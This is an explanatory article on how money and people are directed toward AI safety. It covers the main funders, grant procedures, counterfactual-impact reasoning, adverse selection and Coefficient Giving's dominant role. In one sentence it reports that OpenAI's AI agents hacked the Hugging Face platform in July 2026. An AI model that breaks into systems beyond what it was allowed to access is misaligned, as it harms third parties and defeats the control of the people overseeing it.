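# Directing money and talent toward AI risk: how grantmakers, recruiters and field-builders work, and how their work can go wrong

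## Who moves money and people toward AI risk, and how

AI risk is the chance that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe through misuse, loss of human control or extreme concentration of power. AI safety is the field of research, policy work and advocacy aimed at reducing that chance. Outside the AI companies, private donors pay for a large part of this work, but they rarely choose the projects themselves. They rely on grantmakers, who find, judge and recommend projects for other people's money. Career advisers, recruiters and organisers of courses, fellowships and events bring people into the field. Much of their work is called field-building, because it enlarges or shapes the field without doing its research. A good share of the early money and staff came from effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good.

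### Where the money came from

Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* begins its history in 2000, when Eliezer Yudkowsky founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI first aimed to speed up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a system more capable than humans at any cognitive task. In 2005 it turned to the dangers of such a system, with funding from a small group of private donors led by the investor Peter Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced Thiel to the founders of DeepMind, and Thiel became the company's first investor, so safety donors and AI companies have been connected almost since the donations began.

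In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that the MIT professor Max Tegmark had co-founded. That was more than the roughly $9 million donors gave to all AI safety work in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in AI safety, and that the article's author used to work there. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, opened in 2017. Few other funders were active then, according to EA Funds' *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

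The large sums came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving. It began a programme on AI risk in 2016 and had given $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff. In 2025 alone it gave more than $400 million.

### From a donor to a salary

The couple Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna supply most of Coefficient's money. They decide how much to give and, broadly, to which causes. Coefficient's staff search for projects, but the couple have the final say. 80,000 Hours warns would-be grantmakers that funders may override them, and notes that the couple's foundation, Good Ventures, stopped funding some of Coefficient's sub-causes.

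Other donors start with an adviser or a pooled fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who gives what, describes Longview Philanthropy as mainly an adviser. Longview designs giving strategies for people who give at least $1 million a year, and most of the money it moves goes out through its recommendations. The Astralis Foundation runs a pooled fund with well over a dozen donors. Donors to a pool mostly decide whether to trust its managers, who decide, among other things, whose money to accept. Astralis accepts none from major AI companies or their employees.

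Much of a grantmaker's job is finding people to fund. Grantmakers go to conferences, read new work and ask its author what they would do with a million dollars, or think up an organisation and look for someone to found it. They may also publish a request for proposals, which describes what the funder wants and invites people to apply. A single request can bring in 500 projects. Grantmakers then judge each plan and the people behind it. According to 80,000 Hours, this judgment is less quantitative in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy. Grantmakers mostly use rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar past grants, and reserve calculation for sub-problems such as how many people will attend a conference.

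Grantmakers sometimes have to make awkward judgments about people. In one example that 80,000 Hours blended from real cases, an applicant's last project collapsed because they screamed at subordinates. They have since taken anger management training and seem to get on with their new team. The grantmaker has to decide whether the past behavior should still count against the applicant and, if not, how to monitor for a repeat.

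The grantmaker then sets the terms. It may give the money without restriction, pay for only part of the work, promise more if the grantee reaches a milestone, or fund the same team to do something else. Somebody senior usually has to agree. At Coefficient Giving, leadership formally approves each recommendation but often defers to the staff who know the cause, and experienced staff can approve some grants themselves. Its *Hits-Based Giving* describes one grant that went from proposal to approval in three days.

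Suppose the dollar goes to BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses on AI safety. In 2025, Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years as general support, so BlueDot's managers decide how to spend it. They can hire teachers, and they also make grants, including up to $200,000 for someone leaving another career to work full-time on AI safety or biosecurity. Applying for that grant takes about 45 minutes, and BlueDot replies in 12 days on average. A dollar granted this way helps cover someone's living costs, after one person at Coefficient has chosen BlueDot and another at BlueDot has chosen the recipient. In a related arrangement called regranting, outside individuals get a budget to give away at their own discretion. Manifund, which also publishes the bulletin, runs a public platform for regrantors.

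### From a first course to a job

One research manager at MATS, a research fellowship, spent seven years as a data analyst for the Seattle Mariners baseball team. He took courses from BlueDot and AI Safety Camp, changed careers in 2025, and now helps other newcomers through their first projects.

Researchers more often do a mentored research project between the course and the job. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an invitation to mathematicians, points beginners to MATS and a similar programme called SPAR for their first project. MATS gives each autumn 2026 fellow $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing, plus housing, meals and travel. Afterwards, people join nonprofits, AI companies or government, or start an organisation and apply for a grant.

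Course organisers choose what a newcomer reads first, and so which problems look central. Career advisers choose which jobs to recommend. At MATS, each research stream used to review its own applicants. The summer 2026 cohort was the first with a central review, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of the programme's data. Employers then choose from the people who got through the earlier stages.

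These choices matter more than admissions do in an older discipline. Campos and Schiff point out that the early funders had no university programmes or credentials to go by, so they paid for online courses and training cohorts and in effect created the credentials themselves. The risk is that they mostly select people like themselves. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) makes a similar complaint about research methods. A computational paper can cost under $1,000 and a rigorous study of people using AI can cost hundreds of thousands, yet past grant programmes mainly targeted technical work, and fellowships reflect the same narrow range of methods. The paper argues for research on human subjects, so it has an interest in the matter, but the cost gap alone would push a funder with a fixed budget toward computational work.

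### The main funders

Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026 gives the most complete public comparison. Its figures cover AI safety giving, as far as Manifund could separate it from giving to other causes.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Statement by a managing director |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
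| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Target on a hiring page, since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Upper limit, for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | Plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Recommendations of its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its own forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Private communications with Manifund |
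| Schmidt Sciences | $10m | $20m | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | $11m | Extrapolation from ten months |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about $10m | Estimate from a €50m pledge over three to seven years |
| Manifund | $6m | $8m | Extrapolation from ten months |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly the Long-Term Future Fund) | $1.2m | $4m | Money left when the old fund closed |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. The 2026 total is uncertain because almost every entry in it is a plan, a target or a guess. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of them by November. The 2025 total is more reliable, though the Tactical Opportunities Fund's $15 million is an estimate, Longview's $60 million comes from a staff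 member's post, and Coefficient's $409 million covers only the grants it publishes.

Some dollars also appear twice. Coefficient's grant to BlueDot counts in Coefficient's row and can count again when BlueDot regrants it. The Long-Term Future Fund sent about $2 million of its last money through Lightcone Commons, and the Tactical Opportunities Fund makes some of its grants on Manifund's platform. Manifund thinks the overlap is too small to change the overall picture, which is fair for the totals, but it matters more in the small rows. Of the $7.05 million that moved through Manifund in the first ten months of 2026, $2.77 million came from the Tactical Opportunities Fund.

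### What a grant changes

A donor may pay for a good project that would have happened without them. The counterfactual impact of a grant or a hire is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it. In an example from Campos and Schiff, a grant to a researcher called Alice may add very little if ten other teams are pursuing the same line of work, because one of them might have found her results anyway.

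For a grant, the reasoning fits in one line:

impact = (1 − p) × V + p × A − B

V is the value of the project, and p is the chance that another funder would have paid for it. A is the value of what that other funder does with the money it keeps. B is what the grantmaker's own money would have achieved in its next-best use.

Suppose a grantmaker gives $1 million to a project worth 100 units of good that had a 60% chance of being funded by someone else. The project had a 40% chance of going unfunded, so the grant itself adds an expected 40 units. If the other funder would spend its spare million on something half as good, that adds 60% of 50, or 30 units, for a total of 70. If the grantmaker passed up a grant that would have added 60 units, it made the right choice by 10 units. If the other funder's spare money had achieved nothing, the same choice would have been wrong by 20 units, even though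 the project went equally well.

GiveWell's *The fungibility question* applies this kind of calculation to malaria prevention, one of the areas in which the charity evaluator recommends grants. Its researchers put the chance that one of two large malaria funders would step in at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. They valued those funders' other spending at about 14% of the programme's value. With these numbers, the first two terms of the formula leave about 83% of the programme's value in Sokoto and 44% in Togo. GiveWell's final estimates are further apart, at roughly 30 and 11 times the value of giving cash, so the two places also differ in other ways. When a reader asked why the researchers chose 20%, a staff member replied that such figures are "necessarily subjective guesses". AI safety grantmakers also have to guess p, and they have nothing like GiveWell's estimate of V.

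People disagree about which term deserves more attention. *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual use of its funding* favours B, because most high-impact charities depend on a few thoughtful donors who would otherwise have spent the money on something else good. 80,000 Hours thinks people overrate p, because funders miss things and money that comes late may be no use. It gives the example of two researchers leaving a major AI company, who received seed money from Coefficient for a new organisation. Both had other offers, and the grantmaker Catherine Brewer thinks a slower answer would probably have lost them. This is the funder's account of its own grant, but the point about delay applies to anyone with a job offer in hand.

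Giving money can also lead other funders to give. GiveWell calls this leverage, and the formula above leaves it out. For example, Jaan Tallinn, the main donor to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, offered $10 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons on condition that other funders matched it.

### Why nobody else said yes

A low p can be bad news, because if no other funder wants a project, they may all have missed it, or they may have looked and had good reason to refuse. Adverse selection is the tendency of proposals that are still unfunded to be ones that other funders rejected for good reason. Imagine 100 proposals, half of them good. A first funder with decent judgement accepts 40 of the good ones and 10 of the weak ones. A second funder then chooses from 10 good proposals and 40 weak ones, so the chance that a given proposal is good has fallen from one in two to one in five.

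A volunteer grantmaker at the Long-Term Future Fund collected anonymised cases in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*. One academic presented a common line of inquiry as new. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. Some applications were rejected because of credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data. Several donors said they had paid for projects because they were sure the fund would do so anyway and they could do it faster, but the fund had already rejected some of those projects.

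Funders could remedy this by publishing their reasons, but according to the same post they mostly do not, because the reasons may be private, writing them up takes time, and applicants would stay away if a refusal might become public. Caution also has drawbacks. The grantmaker once held back over minor worries about an applicant, then learned that another funder had gone ahead without the same checks. The grantmaker later found that none of the worries had come true.

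### Betting on a few successes

A commenter from Manifund, replying to that post, doubted that screening out weak grants deserves so much effort. The argument rests on hits-based giving, which means accepting many failures to get a few very large successes. Coefficient's standard example compares two $1 million grants, one certain to prevent 500 deaths and the other with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of doing nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, and Coefficient regards them as equally promising. In 2016 Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, said it was open to supporting work with more than a 90% chance of failure.

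The historical case relies on hits such as Katharine McCormick's support for the research that led to the contraceptive pill. The 2016 essay concedes that such lists suffer from survivorship bias, because they omit forgotten failures. Coefficient names some of its own disappointments. Its funding for gene drives against malaria has advanced the science but not yet saved lives, and after COVID-19 it backed advocacy for pandemic preparedness, but governments never funded most of the preparedness work.

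The approach also loosens ordinary safeguards. The 2016 essay declined to put extremely high weight on avoiding conflicts of interest, the financial or personal ties that could bias a judgement. Its author lived with people who were also interested in impact-focused giving, and argued that shutting out friends' advice would mean missing some of the best ideas. Staff were to disclose such ties internally and seek opposing views.

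Hits-based giving borrows from venture capital, where investors can lose no more than they put in, but a grant can also do harm. The Manifund commenter gave an example with 100 projects. If one is worth +1,000, four are worth −100 each and the rest are worth about zero, funding them all produces a net gain of 600. If two are worth +1,000 each and three are worth −1,000 each, funding them all produces a net loss of 1,000, and careful filtering is worthwhile. The commenter guessed that the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. The case for funding projects without careful filtering depends on that guess, and there is a specific reason to doubt it in AI safety.

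### Safety work that speeds up AI

A capabilities externality is the unintended speeding up of AI progress by work meant to make AI safer. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) defines it with three models. A researcher wants to improve on model A's score on some measure of safety. Models B and C both score better, but C is also more capable in general than A, while B is not. C's gain in general capability is the externality. Truthfulness is hard to separate from capability because one way to make a model say more true things is to make it more accurate, so the paper recommends working on honesty and calibration instead. Training a model on what users prefer also makes it more capable, because users prefer smarter models.

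The paper recommends measuring both safety and general ability, and showing that the safety score improved relative to general ability. It also responds to the objection that some safety problems can only be studied on more capable models, arguing that plenty of neglected problems don't require them and that the rest of the industry will build them anyway. Measuring both works for finished research, but a grantmaker has only a proposal to go on. One of the Long-Term Future Fund's cases is a proposal full of buzzwords and endorsements that the managers, after careful reading, could not distinguish from ordinary work on making AI more capable. Field-building has no equivalent benchmark. Campos and Schiff report that Lightcone Infrastructure, a central organisation in the field, shut down one of its core programmes because of serious concern that it might have helped to accelerate AI.

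### Why donors learn so little

Campos and Schiff argue that donors to AI safety, unlike venture capitalists, mostly never find out which of their bets succeeded, because the events they fear are rare and an extinction happens only once, which leaves few or no cases to learn from. If the catastrophe never comes, nobody can say which grant prevented it, or whether any did. They argue that donors therefore rely on indirect signs, which they choose according to their prior view of what makes AI dangerous. Two grantmakers with different views can reach opposite judgments of the same result.

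This problem is most severe with AI companies. Some donors believe that OpenAI and Anthropic care far more about risk than competitors such as Meta, and that the world is safer with them in the lead. Others hold them chiefly responsible for accelerating AI development and doubt that their safety research makes up for it. Settling the disagreement would require knowing how the technology will develop, what a chief executive really intends and how staff will behave under pressure. Campos and Schiff contrast this with environmental work, where a donor can measure water quality or carbon dioxide emissions. Even if donors agreed on a harm or benefit, they would still have to estimate how much of it would have happened without the grant.

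Their account is right about the final outcome but somewhat too bleak about everything before it. Funders can see whether a grantee did the work. Coefficient's staff forecast the odds that a grant will succeed and track those forecasts over time, and mediocre results from an earlier grant were perhaps the most common reason for refusal among the Long-Term Future Fund's cases. This feedback rewards people who deliver what they promised. It doesn't show whether the promised work helps reduce AI risk, and a project that speeds up AI may deliver on schedule. Even this limited feedback is distorted, because much of it comes from applicants. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that it was hard to believe praise or signs of respect without knowing how much of it was due to their control of the money.

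## Coefficient Giving: one funder with most of the money

Coefficient Giving accounted for about 72% of the AI safety money that Manifund counted for 2025, so a few dozen people at one organisation choose where most of the field's private money goes. Its share will fall to about 54% in 2026 if every funder in Manifund's table meets its plans for that year.

### From GiveWell Labs to Coefficient Giving

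Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. In 2011 Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna started a foundation called Good Ventures, and the two organisations began looking together for grants to make. Their joint project, first called GiveWell Labs, became Open Philanthropy in 2014 and Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures has said that it has no full-time staff and relies on research by Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.

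The couple want to give away their fortune within their lifetimes. By 2024 Good Ventures was close to the yearly spending this requires, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, and the staff began working in earnest for other donors too. By September 2026 the organisation had given away $7 billion, most of it from the couple, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. More than half went to causes other than AI, such as global health and farm animal welfare.

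The AI grants began in 2015. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls that the field was short of both talent and strategic clarity, so the staff funded training programmes and young research centres and gave them room to explore. Berger, who worked on global health at the time, doubted that his colleagues' AI work was as important or tractable as they thought. He now says the early grants have turned out well.

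The later record is more mixed. Coefficient gave $46 million in grants for technical safety research in 2024, and has since admitted that it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making this research more productive. In 2025 its technical team published a detailed request for proposals, and the team's giving rose to $157 million.

### Reconciling the totals

Coefficient's figures for a single year can look contradictory, mainly because they count different things.

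| Figure | Year | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $157m | 2025 | Technical AI safety grants |
| $351m | 2025 | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| $409m | 2025 | Grants on the public lists of two funds |
| over $1bn | 2025 | Giving to all causes |
| over $1bn | 2026 | Expected commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building |
| $2bn | 2026 | Expected giving to all causes |

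Manifund got $409 million by adding up two public lists of grants. The Navigating Transformative AI Fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and the GCR Opportunities Fund (GCR stands for global catastrophic risks, a wider category than AI) listed 43 worth $85.0 million. The $351 million comes from *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by Coefficient Giving's president, Emily Oehlsen.

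The smaller figure isn't simply part of the larger one. It exceeds the total of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund's list by about $27 million, so either some field-building grants belong to the other fund or some grants are missing from the lists. The lists do seem incomplete, because Berger credits the technical team alone with more than 200 grants in 2025, more than the fund's list shows for all its work. The best single figure is probably the total of over $400 million that Coefficient privately reported to 80,000 Hours.

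Oehlsen's totals are commitments, which can cover several years. Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. Kairos, which supports university groups and other routes into AI safety, is getting $50 million over two. If Coefficient counts the full sum in the year of approval, as the word "committed" suggests, some of the billion dollars for 2026 will pay salaries in 2028, and the field's spending will grow more slowly than the totals.

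The 2026 figure is still partly a forecast. In March, Berger warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically that year, because staff would put time into new organisations that could use more money later. Then Coefficient committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025 for the same kinds of work. The two funds' public lists show only $286.9 million for 2026. Manifund found three large grants missing from them: $160 million for Resolution (a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving), more than $70 million for Redwood Research, and $10 million for a mathematicians' institute. With those added, outsiders can identify at least $527 million. The rest may well be real, since grants appear on the lists late, but for now the only evidence for it is Coefficient's own statement.

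### One grant, step by step

Some grants start with a grantmaker's idea. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient, saw that fellowships and other training programmes in AI safety had a strong record. He thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, was well placed to run one that taught practical policy skills, and he suggested it. IAPS had already considered this, and according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and a grant from Coefficient led it to go ahead. IAPS might have started the fellowship later without him, so the difference he made is probably smaller than the value of the whole programme.

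Other searches are more systematic. In Coefficient Giving's *Day in the Life* (2026), Abbey Chaver, who works on AI security, describes listing the research that seemed most necessary, estimating how many people worked on each part, and trying to fill the worst gaps. Chris Bakerlee, a biosecurity grantmaker, once asked a contact whether they had met anyone interesting at a recent event, and the contact named a master's graduate in Europe. After one conversation and a couple of reference checks, Bakerlee recommended a grant so that the graduate could leave their job and work on biosecurity full-time.

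Next the grantmaker tests the plan. Bakerlee describes this stage more fully for a fellowship on AI and biosecurity that an organisation called ERA proposed to him. ERA believed the area was severely short of trained people. Bakerlee tested ERA's assumptions, checked its record with colleagues, considered how the programme might help or do harm, asked for more information and advised on the programme's structure. The grant came slightly less than two months after the proposal.

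Applicants have a reason to present themselves well, so grantmakers also talk to people who have worked closely with them and to experts who can judge their output. Trevor Levin, who works on US policy, asks early on what evidence would be most likely to change his mind. If a proposal looks weak but is outside his expertise, he may try to get fifteen minutes with an expert whose endorsement would reverse his view. If a project's leader seems to have taken on too much, he talks to that person to see how deeply they have thought about the details and the ways the project could fail.

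Some judgements about people are harder to check. The 80,000 Hours guide mentions a remark its author has often heard from grantmakers, that someone wouldn't come across well on Capitol Hill. The remark may be correct, but judging people this way also favours applicants who resemble those the grantmaker has already seen succeed there.

The two sides then settle the terms. Levin describes a call with a grantee to agree on what would count as success. He also spent two hours that day finishing a write-up for the people who decide. Many decisions used to wait on senior staff, whose time was limited, and grantmakers spent longer on their write-ups to spare them follow-up questions. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for the mathematicians' institute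 that the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

The faster procedure leaves fewer people to catch a mistake, and the person who approves the grant knows the project largely through the investigator's write-up. That seems acceptable for a renewal with a long record. For a new organisation, where the evidence is mostly a founder's plan and a few references, a second sceptical reader might be worth the extra week.

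After making a grant, a grantmaker may talk with the grantee every other week or only once a year. The difficult conversations are about poor results. 80,000 Hours heard several stories of grantmakers who had tried to tell a grantee that things were going badly, but the grantee was still shocked when the money stopped.

### Are there too few grantmakers?

Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient who was advertising jobs there, claims in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient would likely move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. He adds that hiring one person fewer usually means "those millions will just sit in an account for another year".

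A rough check supports the first part of the claim. Manifund counts 43 staff on Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams. Dividing $1 billion among them gives about $23 million each, and some of the 43 are presumably managers, which would raise the figure for the rest. Near the end of 2025, the technical team had three grant investigators and was on track to grant $157 million for the year, or more than $50 million per investigator. These averages can mislead, though, because a single grant is worth $160 million and a newcomer's total depends heavily on which grants they handle.

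A commenter who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund objected to the second part, naming five organisations that could each absorb another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. The fund gives people like the commenter a month or two to look around, and they move millions of dollars to such groups because, by common sense, they seem good and short of money. The commenter argued that if this works, Coefficient could do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be doing harm.

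Muehlhauser gave four reasons why a good organisation might still have a budget gap. It may want less of its money to come from Coefficient. It may have uses for more money that would do some good but fall below Coefficient's bar. Its needs may have grown since the last grant, and Coefficient can't re-examine every grantee every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal that nobody has had time to investigate.

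Only the last two are shortages of grantmakers. If Coefficient hired ten more people, an organisation that wants other donors would still want them, and a grant below the bar would still be below it. So unfilled budgets don't prove that grantmakers are in short supply, though the commenter's examples don't refute it either. Better evidence is that Coefficient closed a request for proposals on AI governance because it lacked the staff to run it while also searching for founders. Hazell has said that while he worked there, he regularly saw proposals that were plausibly good enough be rejected or wait too long, mostly for lack of staff.

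It's also unclear why the jobs are hard to fill. Muehlhauser says that Coefficient often hires fewer people than planned in a round, and that it extended the deadline for this one because too few people applied. The commenter had heard that candidates needed about six years' experience. Muehlhauser disagreed and named four people his team had hired during or soon after their studies. Another reader pointed out that all four had gone to Harvard or Oxford. The team can take only so many junior people before it needs more managers, and some candidates can earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies. By mid-October 2026 Coefficient's careers page listed no open roles, although in September Oehlsen had described staff time as the main limit on its impact. Coefficient may have filled its vacancies for the moment.

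### Money moved and good done

If the new grantmaker moves $30 million that would otherwise have waited a year, the gain is only the difference between what the money achieves now and what it would have achieved later, because it would still have been available at the end of that year.

gain = M × (q − d)

M is the amount moved, q is the value of each of the new grantmaker's dollars, and d is the value of the same dollar after the wait. Both q and d are measured in multiples of the good done by an average dollar granted today.

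If the new grants are as good as the average and a delayed dollar is worth 80 cents, moving $30 million gains the equivalent of $6 million of average grants (30 × (1 − 0.8)), a fifth of the headline figure. If the new grants are only 70% as good as the average, moving the same amount loses the equivalent of $3 million (30 × (0.7 − 0.8)).

Much of the disagreement over hiring is therefore about the value of d. Oehlsen thinks the next few years may be decisive, and argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is worth more than money in two years. She also expects a wave of new donors, which would leave fewer good projects for delayed money to fund. If d is 0.3, even grants half as good as the average are worth making. Someone who expects advanced AI to take decades, or who thinks grantmakers will know much more in a year, would choose a higher d and should worry more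 about quality.

It is hard for outsiders to tell whether extra grants are in fact worse. Jake Mendel, a technical grantmaker at Coefficient, wrote in 2025 that his team had roughly tripled both its headcount and its number of grants in a year, while the distribution of impact per dollar stayed about the same. This was the team's assessment of its own work, but his explanation is plausible. A new grantmaker opens up an area that nobody was covering, so the grants they find needn't be ones that colleagues had already rejected. Mendel himself brought knowledge of interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and a colleague said this had improved the team's grants in that area. Such gains should shrink as the team fills the obvious gaps.

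Coefficient has no common measure to settle the question. In global health, it aims for every dollar to do at least 2,000 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. Coefficient doesn't apply that multiple to AI safety, according to 80,000 Hours. Some grants may also do harm, which would make q negative. Grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that they regretted funding advocacy that caused a political backlash and poor research that discredited a promising approach.

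Oehlsen writes that the aim isn't to move money, and that the staff put impact first when the two conflict. She treats the totals as a sign that they are finding more projects they like. But part of the increase comes from larger budgets for the same people. Coefficient now encourages strong grantees to spend more on computing and to pay higher salaries to compete for staff. That may be wise, but paying the same researcher more raises the total without adding a researcher.

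Coefficient gave Redwood Research $36 million in November 2025 and has since recommended more than $70 million over two years. After OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. No market for this kind of work existed when Redwood began, and Berger told Smith that such expertise would clearly not exist without philanthropic support. The investigation is a result that outsiders can see, but it doesn't show whether a second $70 million will do as much as the money before it.

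Dollars granted are also a poor measure of the work Muehlhauser wants from his staff. He wants them to identify gaps and recruit founders, which takes far more time per dollar than renewing a large grant. A grantmaker who spends a year persuading one good founder to start a $1 million project would look unproductive next to a colleague who renews Epoch's grant.

### When most applicants need the same yes

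An applicant whose field has one main funder has a strong reason to propose what that funder likes. Grantmakers notice this but find it hard to prevent. 80,000 Hours describes applicants who go to great lengths to follow suggestions that the grantmaker doesn't feel strongly about, and advises grantmakers to speak carefully so that a passing thought doesn't sound like a condition. Stated preferences also influence what people propose. In September 2026 Coefficient opened Project Tailwind, a call for people to found AI safety organisations, with a list of initiatives it wants and grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Such a list saves applicants from guessing what the funder wants, but it also pulls founders toward problems that Coefficient has already thought of.

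Berger's letter warns against the "strategic funder" trap, in which a funder believes it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors for its plan. The usual protection is to judge each proposal by its own cost-effectiveness, so that a good idea can get funded even if it doesn't fit the funder's strategy. But Berger also wants staff to take charge of whole problems and create organisations to solve them, and he acknowledges that the two aims conflict. A funder with 5% of the money could focus heavily on its own strategy and leave other ideas to other funders, but this is much harder for a funder with more than half.

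Dependence also affects what people will say. After three calls with Coefficient's staff, one critic of its technical grants thought that they were willing to fund more theoretical work but often lacked the background to judge it. The critic suspected that staff rarely gain that background from conversations, because most people who talk to them want money for something specific. An expert asking for a grant can't easily say that the grantmaker has misunderstood the field, and a grantmaker who does hear this can't easily know whether the expert is right or just selling a project.

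Some people do criticise Coefficient in public. Under Muehlhauser's post, one commenter said that its 2017 grant to OpenAI looked terrible in hindsight and asked for public reflection on it before the organisation absorbed more of the field's talent. It is hard to estimate how much criticism goes unsaid, because the people with the most to report also have the most to lose by speaking.

When Coefficient refuses an applicant, the applicant loses access to the largest source of money, and other funders may take the refusal as evidence against the project. Some grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures. Coefficient points out that each dollar these grantees raise from another donor can let them accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures. If such a grantee loses an outside donor, it may have to turn down Coefficient's money as well.

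### The 2024 withdrawal

On 14 June 2024, *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) reported that the foundation was leaving several sub-causes. Good Ventures said these made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that it had expanded quickly and that supporting so many causes had "stretched us too thin". Its leaders wanted fewer strategies, which they believed in and had time for. Good Ventures took responsibility for the decision, which Open Philanthropy's staff had not made, and said it was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up significant opportunities to do good.

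The statement didn't list the sub-causes, but according to other accounts they included work on wild animals, farmed invertebrates such as shrimp and insects, and whether digital minds could matter morally. Berger apologised to the grantees and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

Cuts that were small for Good Ventures could be large for the organisations it funded. In *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*, a forum thread from later that year, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reported that the animal areas Good Ventures was leaving had supported much of its work over the previous 18 months. Another foundation had agreed to fund its insect work through 2026, but its other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. It also estimated, speculatively, that it had lost significant funding for research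 on digital sentience. It had replaced some of that money, but had no long-term commitment from funders. Another participant in the thread relayed Oliver Habryka's statement that Lightcone Infrastructure, which he runs, had also been cut off.

Habryka became the most persistent critic. He believed that talk of limited attention disguised a worry about reputation, and that the new policy was more like a blacklist than a change of priorities. He argued that strange questions had attracted many of the field's most capable people and several of its other donors, and that a main funder that avoided those questions would drive such people away. He also complained that Open Philanthropy had declined to support his attempts to bring in more donors. Another participant questioned this complaint, since Jaan Tallinn was already funding those projects and was their natural backer. Habryka conceded that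 leaving them to Tallinn wasn't a crazy decision.

Moskovitz replied that "PR risk" was too narrow a description, because each contested grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which he had less of than money. He did not want to discover that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. He had once proposed giving an endowment to independent grantmakers, but his team persuaded him that the public would still hold him responsible for the grantmakers' choices. He accepted Habryka's report that his decisions had had a chilling effect within Open Philanthropy, said he hadn't intended it and promised to try to reduce it.

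Despite the tone of the argument, the two accounts agree that Good Ventures stopped funding potentially valuable work because its owners did not want to answer for it. A private donor is entitled to do that, and few people would have noticed if a dozen others had been giving on the same scale. Habryka's complaint has force because there weren't a dozen others. Moskovitz agreed that the field needed more donors, and said his apparent power came from their absence.

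The exits were also partly temporary. In October 2025 Berger announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants on digital minds, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work. Affected organisations needed another source of money to survive the sixteen months in between.

### More donors, or one that knows more?

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), by Berger's staff at Coefficient Giving, gives four reasons for new donors to join. Good Ventures turns down some excellent grants, for example to conservative groups working on AI policy. Policy organisations are more credible when they have a mix of donors, so a group working in Europe benefits from European money. Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots. Finally, the field is still small. Philanthropists gave about $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, roughly twenty times as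 much as they gave to AI safety in 2024.

The post is unusually specific about blind spots. According to the post, Coefficient was late to expand technical grants, and its staff were glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had been making such grants in the meantime. This is good evidence that independent funders are useful even when the largest funder is competent.

The same post claims that outside donors can usually find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gives no calculation, and the claim helps recruit clients. The mechanism makes sense, however. If Good Ventures refuses some projects for reasons other than merit, the best of those will be better than the weakest ones it accepts. The multiple is also an estimate of how much the field loses by relying on one large funder, since it measures how good a project can be and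 still lack funding.

Coefficient has made some progress in finding other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures across all causes, more than twice the 2024 total. It launched two funds that year as part of a wider move toward serving many donors, and it advises more than 20 individuals who give significant sums to AI safety. In AI, it mostly helps donors choose their own grants instead of pooling their money, partly because policy groups need donors whom outsiders can identify.

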